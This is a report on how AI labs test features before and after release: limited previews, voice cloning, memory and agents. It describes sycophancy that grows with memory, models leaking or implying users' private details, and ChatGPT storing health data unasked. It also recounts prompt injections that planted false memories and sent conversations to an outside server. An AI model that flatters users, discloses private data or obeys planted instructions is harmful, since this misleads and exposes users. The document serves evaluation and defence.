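OpenAI also reuses real conversations to test later models. In the method from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the later model writes new replies in past conversations, and evaluators count the faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. But a lab can't replay conversations with a kind of product that nobody has used. Rare faults are also difficult to measure, because direct counting has limited resolution when a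 behaviour is infrequent enough, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Four limited releases compared

| Release | Who had access | Restrictions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 preview, 2022 | About 200 people at first; from May, up to 1,000 new users a week | No commercial use; users asked not to share photorealistic faces | Commercial use allowed in July 2022; waitlist removed in September |
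| DALL·E 3 alpha, 2023 | A small number of ChatGPT users and trusted users on Discord | Access by selection | Added to ChatGPT in October 2023 |
| GPT-4o voice alpha, 2024 | A limited group of ChatGPT users | Preset voices only; no singing | Developers can now design new voices for later models |
| Claude for Chrome pilot, 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan | No financial, adult or pirate sites | Open to all paid plans; financial sites allowed with the user's permission |

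By 18 May 2022, users of the DALL·E 2 preview had created more than 3 million images. OpenAI reported that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of images downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations, or fewer than 15 per 100,000 images downloaded or shared.

The low rate is encouraging, but it covers only what OpenAI's rules prohibited and its systems could detect. It would not reflect a tendency to depict lawyers as men, for example, because such pictures broke no rule. OpenAI had described this kind of bias in the risk document it published with the preview, and it asked early users to flag problematic pictures. It also asked them not to share photorealistic faces, which probably prevented some harm but meant that the preview provided little evidence about what would happen when people did share them.

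In July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people over the coming weeks. At the earlier rate of 1,000 new users a week, reaching that number would have taken about 19 years. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported that by late September more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day. Two days of use now produced more images than the preview had by mid-May. If people had downloaded 2 million images a day and broken the rules as often as preview users, there could have been up to 300 violations daily.

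OpenAI published more detailed findings from the DALL·E 3 alpha. It analysed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures. Some users had not named anyone, but a request for "a famous pop-star" could still produce a recognisable singer. Red teamers had already seen this happen, but the alpha gave OpenAI an estimate of how common such images were and the real prompts that had produced them. The alpha also turned up cases that are easy to overlook when writing a test, such as nudity in a medical setting.

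OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier that checked finished images for public figures. It then tested the launch version on two sets of 500 prompts. The system produced no public figures from the first set, which GPT-4 had written to ask for them. The second set contained prompts from the alpha that were likely to produce public figures, and about 0.7% of the results still contained one. The system refused about 63% of the alpha prompts, and OpenAI didn't say how many of the refused requests the system could have fulfilled safely.

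A difference of three or four pictures is too small to prove that the users' prompts were harder. But the users' prompts were less explicit, and a list of blocked names can't catch a request that contains no name. If OpenAI had used only the synthetic prompts, it would have reported a perfect result.

It is harder to tell what OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o voice alpha. The company published the system card while the alpha was under way, and its main findings, including the model's imitation of users' voices, came from earlier testing. The restrictions are better documented. OpenAI allowed only preset voices and used a classifier to enforce this. It also told the model not to sing, to avoid reproducing copyrighted music, and built filters to block music in the output. As long as the model didn't sing, ordinary use could reveal little about whether those filters would block a song.

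OpenAI described the singing ban as a rule for the limited alpha, but it had already decided to keep the preset voices at general release. It has since relaxed the preset-voice rule for developers. Any API customer can now create a voice for GPT-Live from a written description, as long as the voice sounds adult and the description does not ask for an imitation of a named person.

For the Chrome pilot, Anthropic barred Claude from financial services, adult content and pirated content. It wanted testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers weren't set up for safety-critical or otherwise sensitive work. Both choices reduced the damage an attack could do, but they also removed many of the situations where an attack would matter most. As a result, the pilot couldn't show how Claude would behave on a bank's website.

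Anthropic hoped the pilot would reveal attacks that its controlled tests had missed. But the attack success rates it published in the following months came from staged attacks, so they don't show how often pilot users encountered real ones. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the extension may now open financial sites if the user agrees, while adult and pirate sites remain blocked. Anthropic still strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts.

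### Voice Engine

OpenAI was much more cautious with Voice Engine, which can clone a voice from a 15-second recording. It developed the model in late 2022 and released it in pieces, according to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). In September 2023 Voice Engine began to power ChatGPT's original voice mode, which used only voices recorded by actors. Two months later OpenAI offered developers six preset voices. It reserved cloning for a small group of partners.

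OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 2024) announced that the company would preview the voice-cloning function but not release it widely. Partners had to get explicit consent from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. They could not let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI also watermarked the audio and monitored its use. It said that any wide release should include a check that speakers had knowingly added their voices and a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

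The partners included an education company, a maker of communication devices for people with disabilities, and a health system. They could show OpenAI how the tool was useful, but they were unlikely to show it what a fraudster would try. Still, one of their successes made the danger clear. Doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using the sound from a video made for a school project, and a fraudster could use someone's old video in the same way.

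Voice cloning was already on the market when OpenAI held back its tool. Fortune (2024) noted that several start-ups sold it, some of them to the public, and that New Hampshire was investigating robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice. By limiting the release, OpenAI could still avoid adding a convincing and widely available tool of its own. More than a year after the announcement, BGR reported that only a short list of partners had access.

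OpenAI has since opened voice cloning a little further. In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to a service called Custom Voices, but only for eligible customers, and access is still limited to them. A customer must upload a recording of the speaker reading a set consent sentence, along with a sample of the same person's voice. This closely resembles the verification OpenAI called for in 2024. The company's current documentation doesn't mention a no-go list or specify whether Custom Voices uses Voice Engine or a successor.

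### The argument for releasing weak agents early

Anthropic gave a different reason for releasing computer use in October 2024. It considered the new skill mainly a way for Claude to apply abilities it already had, and the model still needed only the company's existing safeguards. Later models might pose catastrophic risks that computer use could make worse, so Anthropic chose to introduce the skill early and start dealing with safety problems "before the stakes are too high".

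The history of prompt injection gives this argument some support. Anthropic took nearly two years to go from naming the problem to achieving low attack success rates in its 2026 browser tests. If it had waited for a more capable model, it might have started that work later, with an agent that could do more damage.

A lab can stage attacks on an agent without releasing it, and most of the published progress came from staged attacks. Anthropic's argument depends on public use revealing something that such tests would miss. Public use of a weak agent may reveal little. Claude could not yet drag or zoom, and it made frequent mistakes, so people had good reason not to trust it with important work and criminals had little reason to target it. A first few months with few incidents would be poor evidence about a later model that people trusted with their email.

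The stakes in 2024 were lower than they would be with future models, but there were still risks. Anthropic released computer use two weeks before the US elections and took special precautions, such as monitoring election-related requests and steering Claude away from posting on social media and registering web domains.

The argument also rests on the assumption that labs will eventually build these agents. Two days before the Chrome pilot, Willison predicted that the whole idea of an agentic browser extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". If he is right, an early release only exposes people to a problem that feedback cannot solve.

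### Objections to learning from users

A limited release moves some of the risk from the lab to its users. Anthropic tells Claude in Chrome users that they remain responsible for everything it does on their behalf, including purchases and messages. Pilot users had at least volunteered after reading a warning, but a successful attack could also expose emails sent to them by people who had done neither.

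Vox's 2022 article on DALL·E 2 granted that real use reveals things no one can predict, but doubted that this justified releasing a preview of a model with known problems. OpenAI already knew that the model produced stereotypes and didn't know how to prevent them. The objection is persuasive for bias, which OpenAI could have continued to study privately, but weaker for faults like public figures appearing in images unrequested, because their frequency depends on what people ask for.

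Early users are also a poor sample of later ones. The first few hundred people with access to DALL·E 2 included OpenAI's own employees and board members. Once the group had grown to the low thousands, a Platformer writer got in because someone at OpenAI saw a post about wanting to try it, according to *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. Subscribers in the Chrome pilot paid up to $200 a month, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025). Such people may be much better than most at spotting technical faults and much less likely to fall for scams. Attackers are missing from the sample too, because planting instructions on web pages is hardly worthwhile when only 1,000 people use the agent.

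Adding more users to a limited release doesn't necessarily correct for how they were selected. If a lab selects careful people with little to lose, a group of 100,000 will give a more precise estimate of how often problems occur among such people, but not among its future customers. A lab could instead reserve places for people who resemble those customers, and pay professional attackers to target consenting testers.

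A preview can also lead competitors to invest more in the technology, as OpenAI warned in its risk document for DALL·E 2. Google revealed its own image generator, Imagen, in May 2022, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI expands access to its DALL-E text-to-image model*. That was only a month after the preview, so Google must have begun its work earlier, and the preview at most affected when it announced the results.

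A slow release also gives competitors time to get ahead. When OpenAI dropped the waitlist in September, one reader argued that DALL·E had "missed the boat" because Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had emerged in the meantime (comment reproduced in Tsai, 2022, *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist*). A lab that expects this to happen again has a reason to shorten its next preview, regardless of what testers are finding.

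Harms that develop slowly are the hardest to detect in a limited release. The DALL·E 2 preview lasted about 15 weeks before the beta, which was long enough to find gaps in a filter but too short to learn whether illustrators were losing work or people were losing trust in photographs. OpenAI had admitted in March 2022 that its internal studies of social impact often "raised more questions than answers". Jones and colleagues similarly note that, in forecasting, data from a beta test can make the test queries more realistic but don't account for changes over time.

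More users can make up for a short trial when a fault is rare, because each conversation is another chance to see it, but not when the harm builds up in one person over time. If 1,000 people each use a voice mode for a week, the lab has 1,000 weeks of use to study but no evidence about anyone's second week. To study emotional dependence, it would have to follow the same people for months and compare them with similar people who didn't have the product.

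## Memory features and other launches with little published evaluation

Labs have published much less about testing memory than about testing voice modes or computer-use agents. OpenAI introduced memory in a blog post. For the other large labs, *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Gemini's release notes of November 2024 and an Anthropic news post of September 2025. None of the three labs appears to have issued a separate system card for memory.

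### Three versions of ChatGPT's memory

In the version of memory that OpenAI began testing in February 2024, ChatGPT wrote short notes about the user during a conversation. People who have extracted the hidden instructions of such assistants report that the system usually adds all the notes to the model's context (the text it reads before answering) at the start of each new conversation. The model itself doesn't change. It can take into account that a user is vegetarian because a note in its context says so, and that note is there even when the user asks about tax.

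In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well as the notes. The feature used the first version of a method OpenAI calls "dreaming", in which a background process goes through a user's chats and selects what to carry forward. In June 2025 free users got a lighter version that covered recent conversations.

OpenAI built the third version, released in June 2026, entirely on this method. ChatGPT now writes a profile of the user in prose, under headings such as work and travel, and revises it over time. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of "You're going to Singapore in July", which becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Saved notes had often become outdated, so a user back in California might still have got restaurant tips for Singapore.

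The newer versions are more useful but harder to check. With the first version, a user or evaluator could read the list of notes and delete a wrong one. Users can read and correct a summary of the new profile, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may not show everything ChatGPT remembers, according to *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* in Tom's Guide.

### What OpenAI promised and what it measured

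In February 2024 OpenAI wrote that it was taking steps to "assess and mitigate biases" and to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. It didn't say how it assessed the biases or how often the steering worked.

Under the April 2025 update, users could switch off saved notes or the use of past chats, and ChatGPT would not use past chats by default for anyone who had already opted out of memory. OpenAI added the update above the original post but did not say whether its promise about health details also applied to what ChatGPT gathered from old conversations. This omission was important because a past chat may contain a medical question that ChatGPT was not supposed to save.

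OpenAI did publish test results in June 2026, but the tests measured how useful memory was. The first used questions that ChatGPT could answer well only by recalling a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. The second checked whether ChatGPT followed the user's preferences, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. The third used questions whose right answer depended on how much time had passed.

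The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% for the 2024 system to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. The newest version still failed about one in six tests of recall and a quarter of those involving time.

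All three tests reward ChatGPT for using a memory when it should. A model that mentioned the user's diagnosis in every reply could do well on the first test. OpenAI named sensitive information as a hazard but reported no test of whether ChatGPT leaves out a memory that is irrelevant or private, or of whether the profile omits health details.

### What ChatGPT saved

Outside researchers have since checked the promise about sensitive information. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 80 people obtained their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and gave them to the researchers. The records included each call ChatGPT had made to the internal tool that saves a memory. They contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the participants.

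Dash and colleagues searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and found an explicit request behind only 84 of the memories, or 4%. ChatGPT had saved the rest without an explicit request. OpenAI's launch post had said that ChatGPT might pick up details itself, but few readers would have guessed how often it would do so. The true share of requested memories may be somewhat higher, because the paper lists only English search terms and 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

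About 7% of the memories contained data specially protected under European law, such as health or religion, and 35% of participants had health information stored. This seems to contradict OpenAI's policy, although the policy allows ChatGPT to save such details on request, and the paper doesn't report how many of the health memories users requested. Health appeared in 61% of the specially protected memories, or about 88 memories. Even if all 84 detected requests had been about health, they would not quite account for these memories.

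The labels are less certain than the counts because GPT-4o assigned them, and in a sample of 100 memories it agreed with the human annotators 74% of the time on average. But the labeling error would have to be very large, and mostly in one direction, for it to be true that ChatGPT rarely stored health details without being asked.

Some memories are sensitive without fitting any legal category. The researchers give the example of a note that a named user "has a fear of failure", particularly about major career decisions. By their count, 52% of the memories contained psychological information, including ordinary preferences and plans. Even if a rule against storing health details worked perfectly, it could still allow the note about fear of failure to be stored.

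Anthropic has since adopted a similar rule for Claude. Since an update in August 2026, Claude doesn't store information about subjects such as health, religion or political beliefs unless the user turns this on, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026). Users can also see what Claude remembers topic by topic. Experience with ChatGPT suggests that someone should measure how often Claude follows the rule.

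### Planted memories

Within months, in 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the hazard that OpenAI had omitted at launch. He showed that instructions hidden in a document or web page could make ChatGPT save a false memory when a user asked it to read that document or page. The false memory then influenced later, unrelated conversations. OpenAI at first closed Rehberger's report, saying the problem was a safety issue and not a security vulnerability.

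Rehberger then demonstrated a planted memory that made ChatGPT's Mac app keep sending the user's conversations to an outside server. In September 2024 OpenAI blocked that way of sending out data, which reduced the damage a planted memory could do, but hostile content could still create one.

An injected memory is worse than an ordinary prompt injection because it can affect later chats without the user visiting the attacker's page again. Deleting the original chat doesn't remove the memory. OpenAI said this in its launch post but didn't connect it to attackers.

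Also in September 2024, ChatGPT began to tell users when it had updated a memory, a change that OpenAI attributed to feedback from the earlier test. The notice gives attentive users a chance to catch a planted note. It helps less with a profile that ChatGPT writes in the background, because ChatGPT can update the profile without anything happening in the conversation the user is looking at.

A background process could also make a planted statement harder to recognise. In *HEAMS*, a set of tests for memory systems, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) warn that "consolidation", the merging and reorganising of stored memories, can make malicious content look more trustworthy. This can happen, for instance, when the system folds a stranger's sentence into a general summary of the user. They say a memory system should resist this, but none of their tests measures whether it does. OpenAI's 2026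 system depends on this kind of merging.

There is some evidence that defences work. The same researchers used an existing benchmark to plant misleading content in MilaMem, a memory system they had built for research. Screening memories either before storage or before use made the system more resistant.

### Why OpenAI switched memory off for its agent

OpenAI was much more cautious with memory when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and disabled it in the agent because a prompt injection might try to extract saved information. An attacker who took over the agent could still reach accounts the user was logged in to, but not personal details from months of unrelated chats. Disabling memory should also have stopped a hostile web page from planting a memory through the agent, although the system card mentions only data theft.

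The agent's test results support the decision. Attempts to steal data already in the conversation succeeded 22% of the time before other safeguards were applied. The user's saved notes would have been exposed to the same attacks if the system had added them to the context, as it did in ordinary chats.

It is unclear whether OpenAI later restored memory, though the company wrote that it might revisit the decision to launch without it. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists access to chat history and stored memories among the product's features, but also records that memory was off at launch. That suggests a change by the end of 2025, but the entry doesn't date the change and may describe ChatGPT as a whole.

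Since August 2026, Anthropic has let Claude's memory carry over between its chatbot and Cowork, a desktop agent that performs multi-step tasks. Anthropic's newer models are far better at resisting prompt injection than the agent OpenAI was protecting in 2025, which makes sharing memory easier to defend. But an injected instruction that gets through can now stay in memory. Public tests don't yet help much in assessing this risk, because the HEAMS tests cover only chat, not web browsing or computer use.

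### Outside tests of privacy and deletion

Researchers have published several tests of memory since late 2025. Most of them measure whether a model passes on a stored detail in the wrong setting. They are based on "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's argument that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the situation. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know about an illness but may not want an employer to. Leading models had violation rates of up to 69% on CIMemories, an early benchmark of this kind, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026).

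Pulipaka and colleagues studied a milder fault, in which a memory from one part of a user's life distorts an answer about another. They gave 18 models a question and a set of memories, some of them irrelevant to it. The median model failed on 53% of the 200 cases, with failure rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. When the researchers replaced the memories with random ones from other cases, failures fell to between a half and a twelfth of their former level, so the particular memories were causing most of the failures. The researchers also used another set of questions to test whether memory makes models more flattering, and nearly all the models did worse on those questions.

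The researchers got the 53% figure by using a search program to find cases likely to cause failures and counting a case as failed if any one of three answers was bad. The figure therefore doesn't mean that memory spoils half of all conversations. If the three answers failed independently and equally often, a failure rate of about 22% per answer would produce the 53%. Since some cases are harder than others, the average failure rate for a single answer to these deliberately difficult questions is probably between 22% and 53%.

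Gemini 3 Pro failed to use a memory in only 4% of the cases in which it should have, but it used irrelevant memories in 59.5% of the other cases. GPT-5.2 was the best at ignoring irrelevant memories, but failed to use relevant ones 23% of the time. Across all 18 models, the two abilities were only weakly related. OpenAI's rising recall scores in 2026 are therefore little evidence of whether ChatGPT has become better at ignoring irrelevant memories.

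Filtering can reduce intrusions, but it also makes useful recall fail more often. When the researchers passed on only memories whose wording was similar enough to the question, the average intrusion rate fell from 50% to zero, but the failure rate in cases where memory would have helped rose from 20% to 97%. A less strict filter, in which a second model picked the relevant memories, cut intrusions to 31% and raised failures of useful recall from 19% to 27%.

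Goel and colleagues measured privacy and deletion in the same systems. They connected several memory systems to one model and gave it 729 tasks in which some stored details were appropriate to share and others weren't. Separately, they made 100 requests to forget a fact that the model had shown it could recall.

| Memory system | Helpful answers | Tasks with a leak | Deletion requests that worked |
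|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context | 94.7% | 69.0% | 0 of 100 |
| Mem0 | 76.7% | 68.9% | 0 of 100 |
| Letta | 76.3% | 62.3% | 19 of 100 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 94.8% | 71.7% | 0 of 100 |
| MilaMem | 74.9% | 57.6% | 47 of 100 |
| MilaMem, screening before use | 70.1% | 31.8% | not tested |

The screening in the last row withheld sensitive memories unless the task clearly needed them. It nearly halved the leaks and lowered helpfulness by about five percentage points, which seems a worthwhile trade-off for a personal assistant.

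The deletion results are poor, though some of the zeros come from how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0 can delete a record by its number, but the test didn't give the model access to that function. HippoRAG 2 deletes only text that matches exactly, so it could not act on "please forget my old address". MilaMem's result is more worrying because it was designed to handle such requests and still failed more than half of them. Even when it succeeded, it only hid the memory from searches and kept the text in a log.

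These figures show which claims need testing, but they can't be applied to ChatGPT or Claude because none of the systems is theirs. OpenAI told users in its launch post, "If you want ChatGPT to forget something, just tell it", but it has published no figure for how often that works. It has also suggested asking ChatGPT what it remembers. When the researchers asked their systems the same question, the answers scored between 66% and 84% for completeness and accuracy.

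A model can also reveal a secret without stating it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants on routine messages, such as a hotel booking, for users whose memories pointed to a condition like diabetes. An assistant might ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, from which the travel coordinator could guess that the user has diabetes. Another model played the recipient and named up to three likely secrets. To account for lucky guesses, the researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses for the same users without the sensitive memories.

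When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash stated the secret in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still infer it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases, respectively. Each case allowed five replies, and one revealing reply was enough to count. An evaluator who only searched the replies for the word "diabetes" would have concluded that these models almost never revealed the secret. The instruction still helped GPT-6.1 Sol, reducing the share of cases in which the recipient could infer the secret from 40.8% to 25.2% while barely affecting how well the model did the tasks.

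All these tests start with a fixed set of memories, but real memories accumulate. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) simulated a user with 24 personal attributes who talked to a support agent over many sessions. An agent with memory tended to mention earlier details or assume things about the user. The user confirmed these or left them uncorrected, and they became part of the record. The record therefore revealed more about the user than it did without memory, and the gap widened from session to session. Telling the agent not to state or assume such attributes removed nearly all of this difference while keeping most of the improvement in its answers. Real people may correct an assistant more often than a simulated user does, but a lab that tests one conversation at a time would not see this effect.

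### The AI Agent Index

Labs have also released products other than memory features with little published testing. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues examined the public record for 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates. Each could act with some independence, was available to the public, needed no programming and had either a large following or a prominent developer. The researchers tried to fill in 45 fields of information for each product, 1,350 in total.

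Seven of the researchers each handled particular fields for all 30 products, and a second person checked every entry. They used only public information and didn't test the products. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 fields on safety and social impact (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no public information about testing by outsiders. Nine developers had, however, published scores for what their agents could do.

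The researchers placed Perplexity's browser, Comet, in the index's highest range of independence because it works without asking for approval once the user gives it a task. They found no safety evaluation specific to Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection and outsiders had reported several prompt injection weaknesses in the browser. HubSpot, which sells agents to businesses, reported that an outside firm had tried to break into its product but did not disclose the method or results.

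A developer with an empty field may still have done testing. Companies that sell to other businesses may share results privately with customers, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed documents in languages other than English and Chinese.

### Whether a feature needs its own evaluation

OpenAI's posts suggest a general argument for publishing so little about memory, though the company hasn't set it out. The model behind the feature had already gone through safety tests, and a model that refuses to help with a crime should still refuse when the user's name is stored in memory. Users could also view or delete their memories, turn the feature off, or use a temporary chat without memory. Most new features don't warrant a full system card, and writing one for each would take staff away from other safety work.

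The first point holds for hazards that memory doesn't affect, but not for planted memories, unwanted disclosure or failed deletion. A model without memory can't have these faults, so testing it can't detect them. Staufer and colleagues make the same objection about agents, whose safety depends on their tools, memory and rules as well as on the model.

User controls are a safeguard, especially the off switch and the temporary chat, which don't depend on the model's judgement. The other controls work only if the user notices a problem, which is hard to do when ChatGPT has saved memories without being asked and the summary it shows may be incomplete. Goel and colleagues add that stored information outlasts the conversation or agent that collected it, and they think the memory system itself should be responsible for protecting it. They have drafted a standard card for memory systems, which would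 cover how a system stores and deletes information as well as its test results.

OpenAI could have answered most of the criticism with a short addendum reporting how often ChatGPT saved sensitive details without being asked, how often requests to forget worked, and how often a malicious web page could add a memory. Each figure would have required a few hundred staged conversations, far less work than OpenAI put into evaluating the voice mode.

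The law gives labs little reason to publish a report on a memory feature. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A memory feature changes the text that a model receives and can leave the model itself unchanged, so a lab could reasonably argue that the requirement doesn't apply. The largest developers must also summarise their risk assessments, but these concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, rather than much smaller harms such as a leaked diagnosis.

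The main duties in the EU's AI Act for general-purpose AI likewise apply to models. The accompanying code of practice comes closer to covering features, because companies that sign it agree to update their safety report on a powerful model when its use or its integration into other systems changes materially. But these reports deal with large-scale "systemic" risks and go to the EU's AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

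European data protection law applies to a feature even when the model isn't new, because its duties depend on what a company does with personal data. A company must assess new processing that is likely to put people at high risk, but it doesn't have to publish the assessment. The law also gives people a right to a copy of their data. Eighty users obtained their records this way, and without those records Dash and colleagues could not have checked what ChatGPT was saving.

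## Studies of people who use voice and memory over time

ChatGPT's records can show what it saved about someone, but not whether using it changed that person's life. Suppose a user says goodnight to a voice mode and gets a friendly answer. A grader would approve the answer, and it would be harmless for most people. It might matter for a user who no longer calls friends in the evening, but the grader couldn't tell that from the transcript.

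Emotional dependence is a change in a person over weeks or months, so evaluators can't measure it by grading a model's replies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab point out that the harm may not occur within any single conversation. They add that it can be hard to tell whether a model is pushing a user towards emotional conversations or going along with what the user already wanted.

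### OpenAI's persuasion experiment

Before it published the GPT-4o card in August 2024, OpenAI tested whether the voice mode could persuade people politically, but not whether they became emotionally dependent on it. The more than 3,800 participants were in US states where forecasters considered the Senate race safe. They listened to an audio clip or had a spoken conversation, with either GPT-4o or a human as the speaker. OpenAI then measured how far their hypothetical party preferences had shifted.

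GPT-4o's clips had 78% of the persuasive effect of the human clips, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of the human conversations. When OpenAI surveyed people again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared, at 0.8% for AI conversations and −0.72% for AI clips. OpenAI rated the voice mode low risk under thresholds it had set in advance. GPT-4o's text just reached medium risk because it was more persuasive than professional human writing in three of 12 comparisons, though not overall.

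The experiment is reasonable evidence that hearing GPT-4o once doesn't sway voters more than hearing a person once. But OpenAI published the ratios without the size of the human effect, so readers can't tell how much people's preferences moved. The two ratios also have different baselines, so they don't show that clips were more persuasive than conversations.

One short exposure can't show what happens when someone talks to the same voice every evening and comes to trust it. Party preference is also fairly stable in most adults, so the result may not carry over to decisions about medicine or marriage. A voice mode can hold millions of conversations at once, so an effect 65% as large as a human's could still add up across a population. The follow-up makes this less concerning, since an effect that disappears within a week would matter mainly just before a vote.

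### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In March 2025, seven months after the GPT-4o card, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies of emotional reliance. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, a randomised trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, gave them ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. 981 participants completed the study.

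The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voices were versions of advanced voice mode, with instructions that made the neutral one more professional and the engaging one warmer. They also assigned each person personal topics (such as a treasured memory), practical topics (such as budgeting) or no set topic. This produced nine groups of about 109 people each. ChatGPT's memory was on for both text and voice, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of memory.

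Participants answered questionnaires on loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or unhealthy) use. On average they were less lonely at the end than at the start, but they also socialised less. The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show that ChatGPT caused either change.

In the first version of the results, people in the voice groups were less lonely and less dependent, and had less problematic use, than people in the text group who had used ChatGPT for the same length of time. Much of this advantage disappeared with longer use, and people who used the neutral voice for a long time socialised less and had more problematic use than text users.

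In October 2025 the researchers revised the paper, now titled *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. They no longer report a benefit from voice, as none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

Random assignment couldn't fix one weakness in the original comparison. How long people used ChatGPT depended partly on their assigned group, and the heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic. If an engaging voice leads some people to talk for longer, comparing them with text users who spent just as long means comparing different kinds of people.

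The lack of significant effects doesn't prove that voice is harmless. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.22 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, and would often miss anything smaller. A rare harm would be even harder to detect. If one user in 100 became seriously dependent, about three people per mode would be affected, too few to change the average noticeably.

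More than 60% of the people recruited didn't finish, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of week one, so they would have missed any change in the first few days. They acknowledged that 28 days may be too short, and that people told what to talk about may not become as attached as they would if they chose the topics themselves.

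### How people used voice outside the trial

In the second study, Phang and colleagues analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. To protect privacy, they used 25 automated classifiers instead of human readers to detect signs such as a user seeking support or the model using a pet name. They compared a random sample of advanced voice mode users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day.

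The researchers looked most closely at about 6,000 power users who mainly spoke English. Most of these people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered classifiers regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. Over three months, most people's use stayed the same or became less emotional, while a small group's became more emotional. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase.

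In a preliminary sample of about 399,000 conversations, most classifiers detected emotional signs three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. But when the researchers assigned people to a mode in the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users spoke more emotionally. People who want an emotional conversation probably tend to choose voice, so OpenAI could easily have misattributed the difference to voice itself if it had only had usage data.

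The two studies therefore support only part of the concern in the GPT-4o system card. They show that some people use ChatGPT in emotionally dependent ways, and that these people are concentrated among the heaviest users. They don't support OpenAI's suggestion that humanlike audio may increase the risk, though they can't rule it out. OpenAI had promised in the card to study the question further, and did so with outside researchers, but only after the product was in wide use.

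### Memory and flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of sound judgement. It can occur without memory, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an overly flattering model in April 2025. But with memory, a user's old opinion can influence an answer even when the user hasn't mentioned it in the current conversation, which *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) gives as a main difference from ordinary sycophancy.

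Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts based on Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

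Each model answered with no background, with a student's full chats, or with a short memory profile drawn from those chats. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic with no background | Change with full chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
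| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For the first three models, a summary of the chats had a much larger effect than the chats themselves. The researchers suggest that the instruction to personalise, which came with the profile, may matter more than the information in it. The increase doesn't seem inevitable, given GPT 5.1's result. The researchers made the memory profiles with their own method, so these figures don't measure the effects of the memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude.

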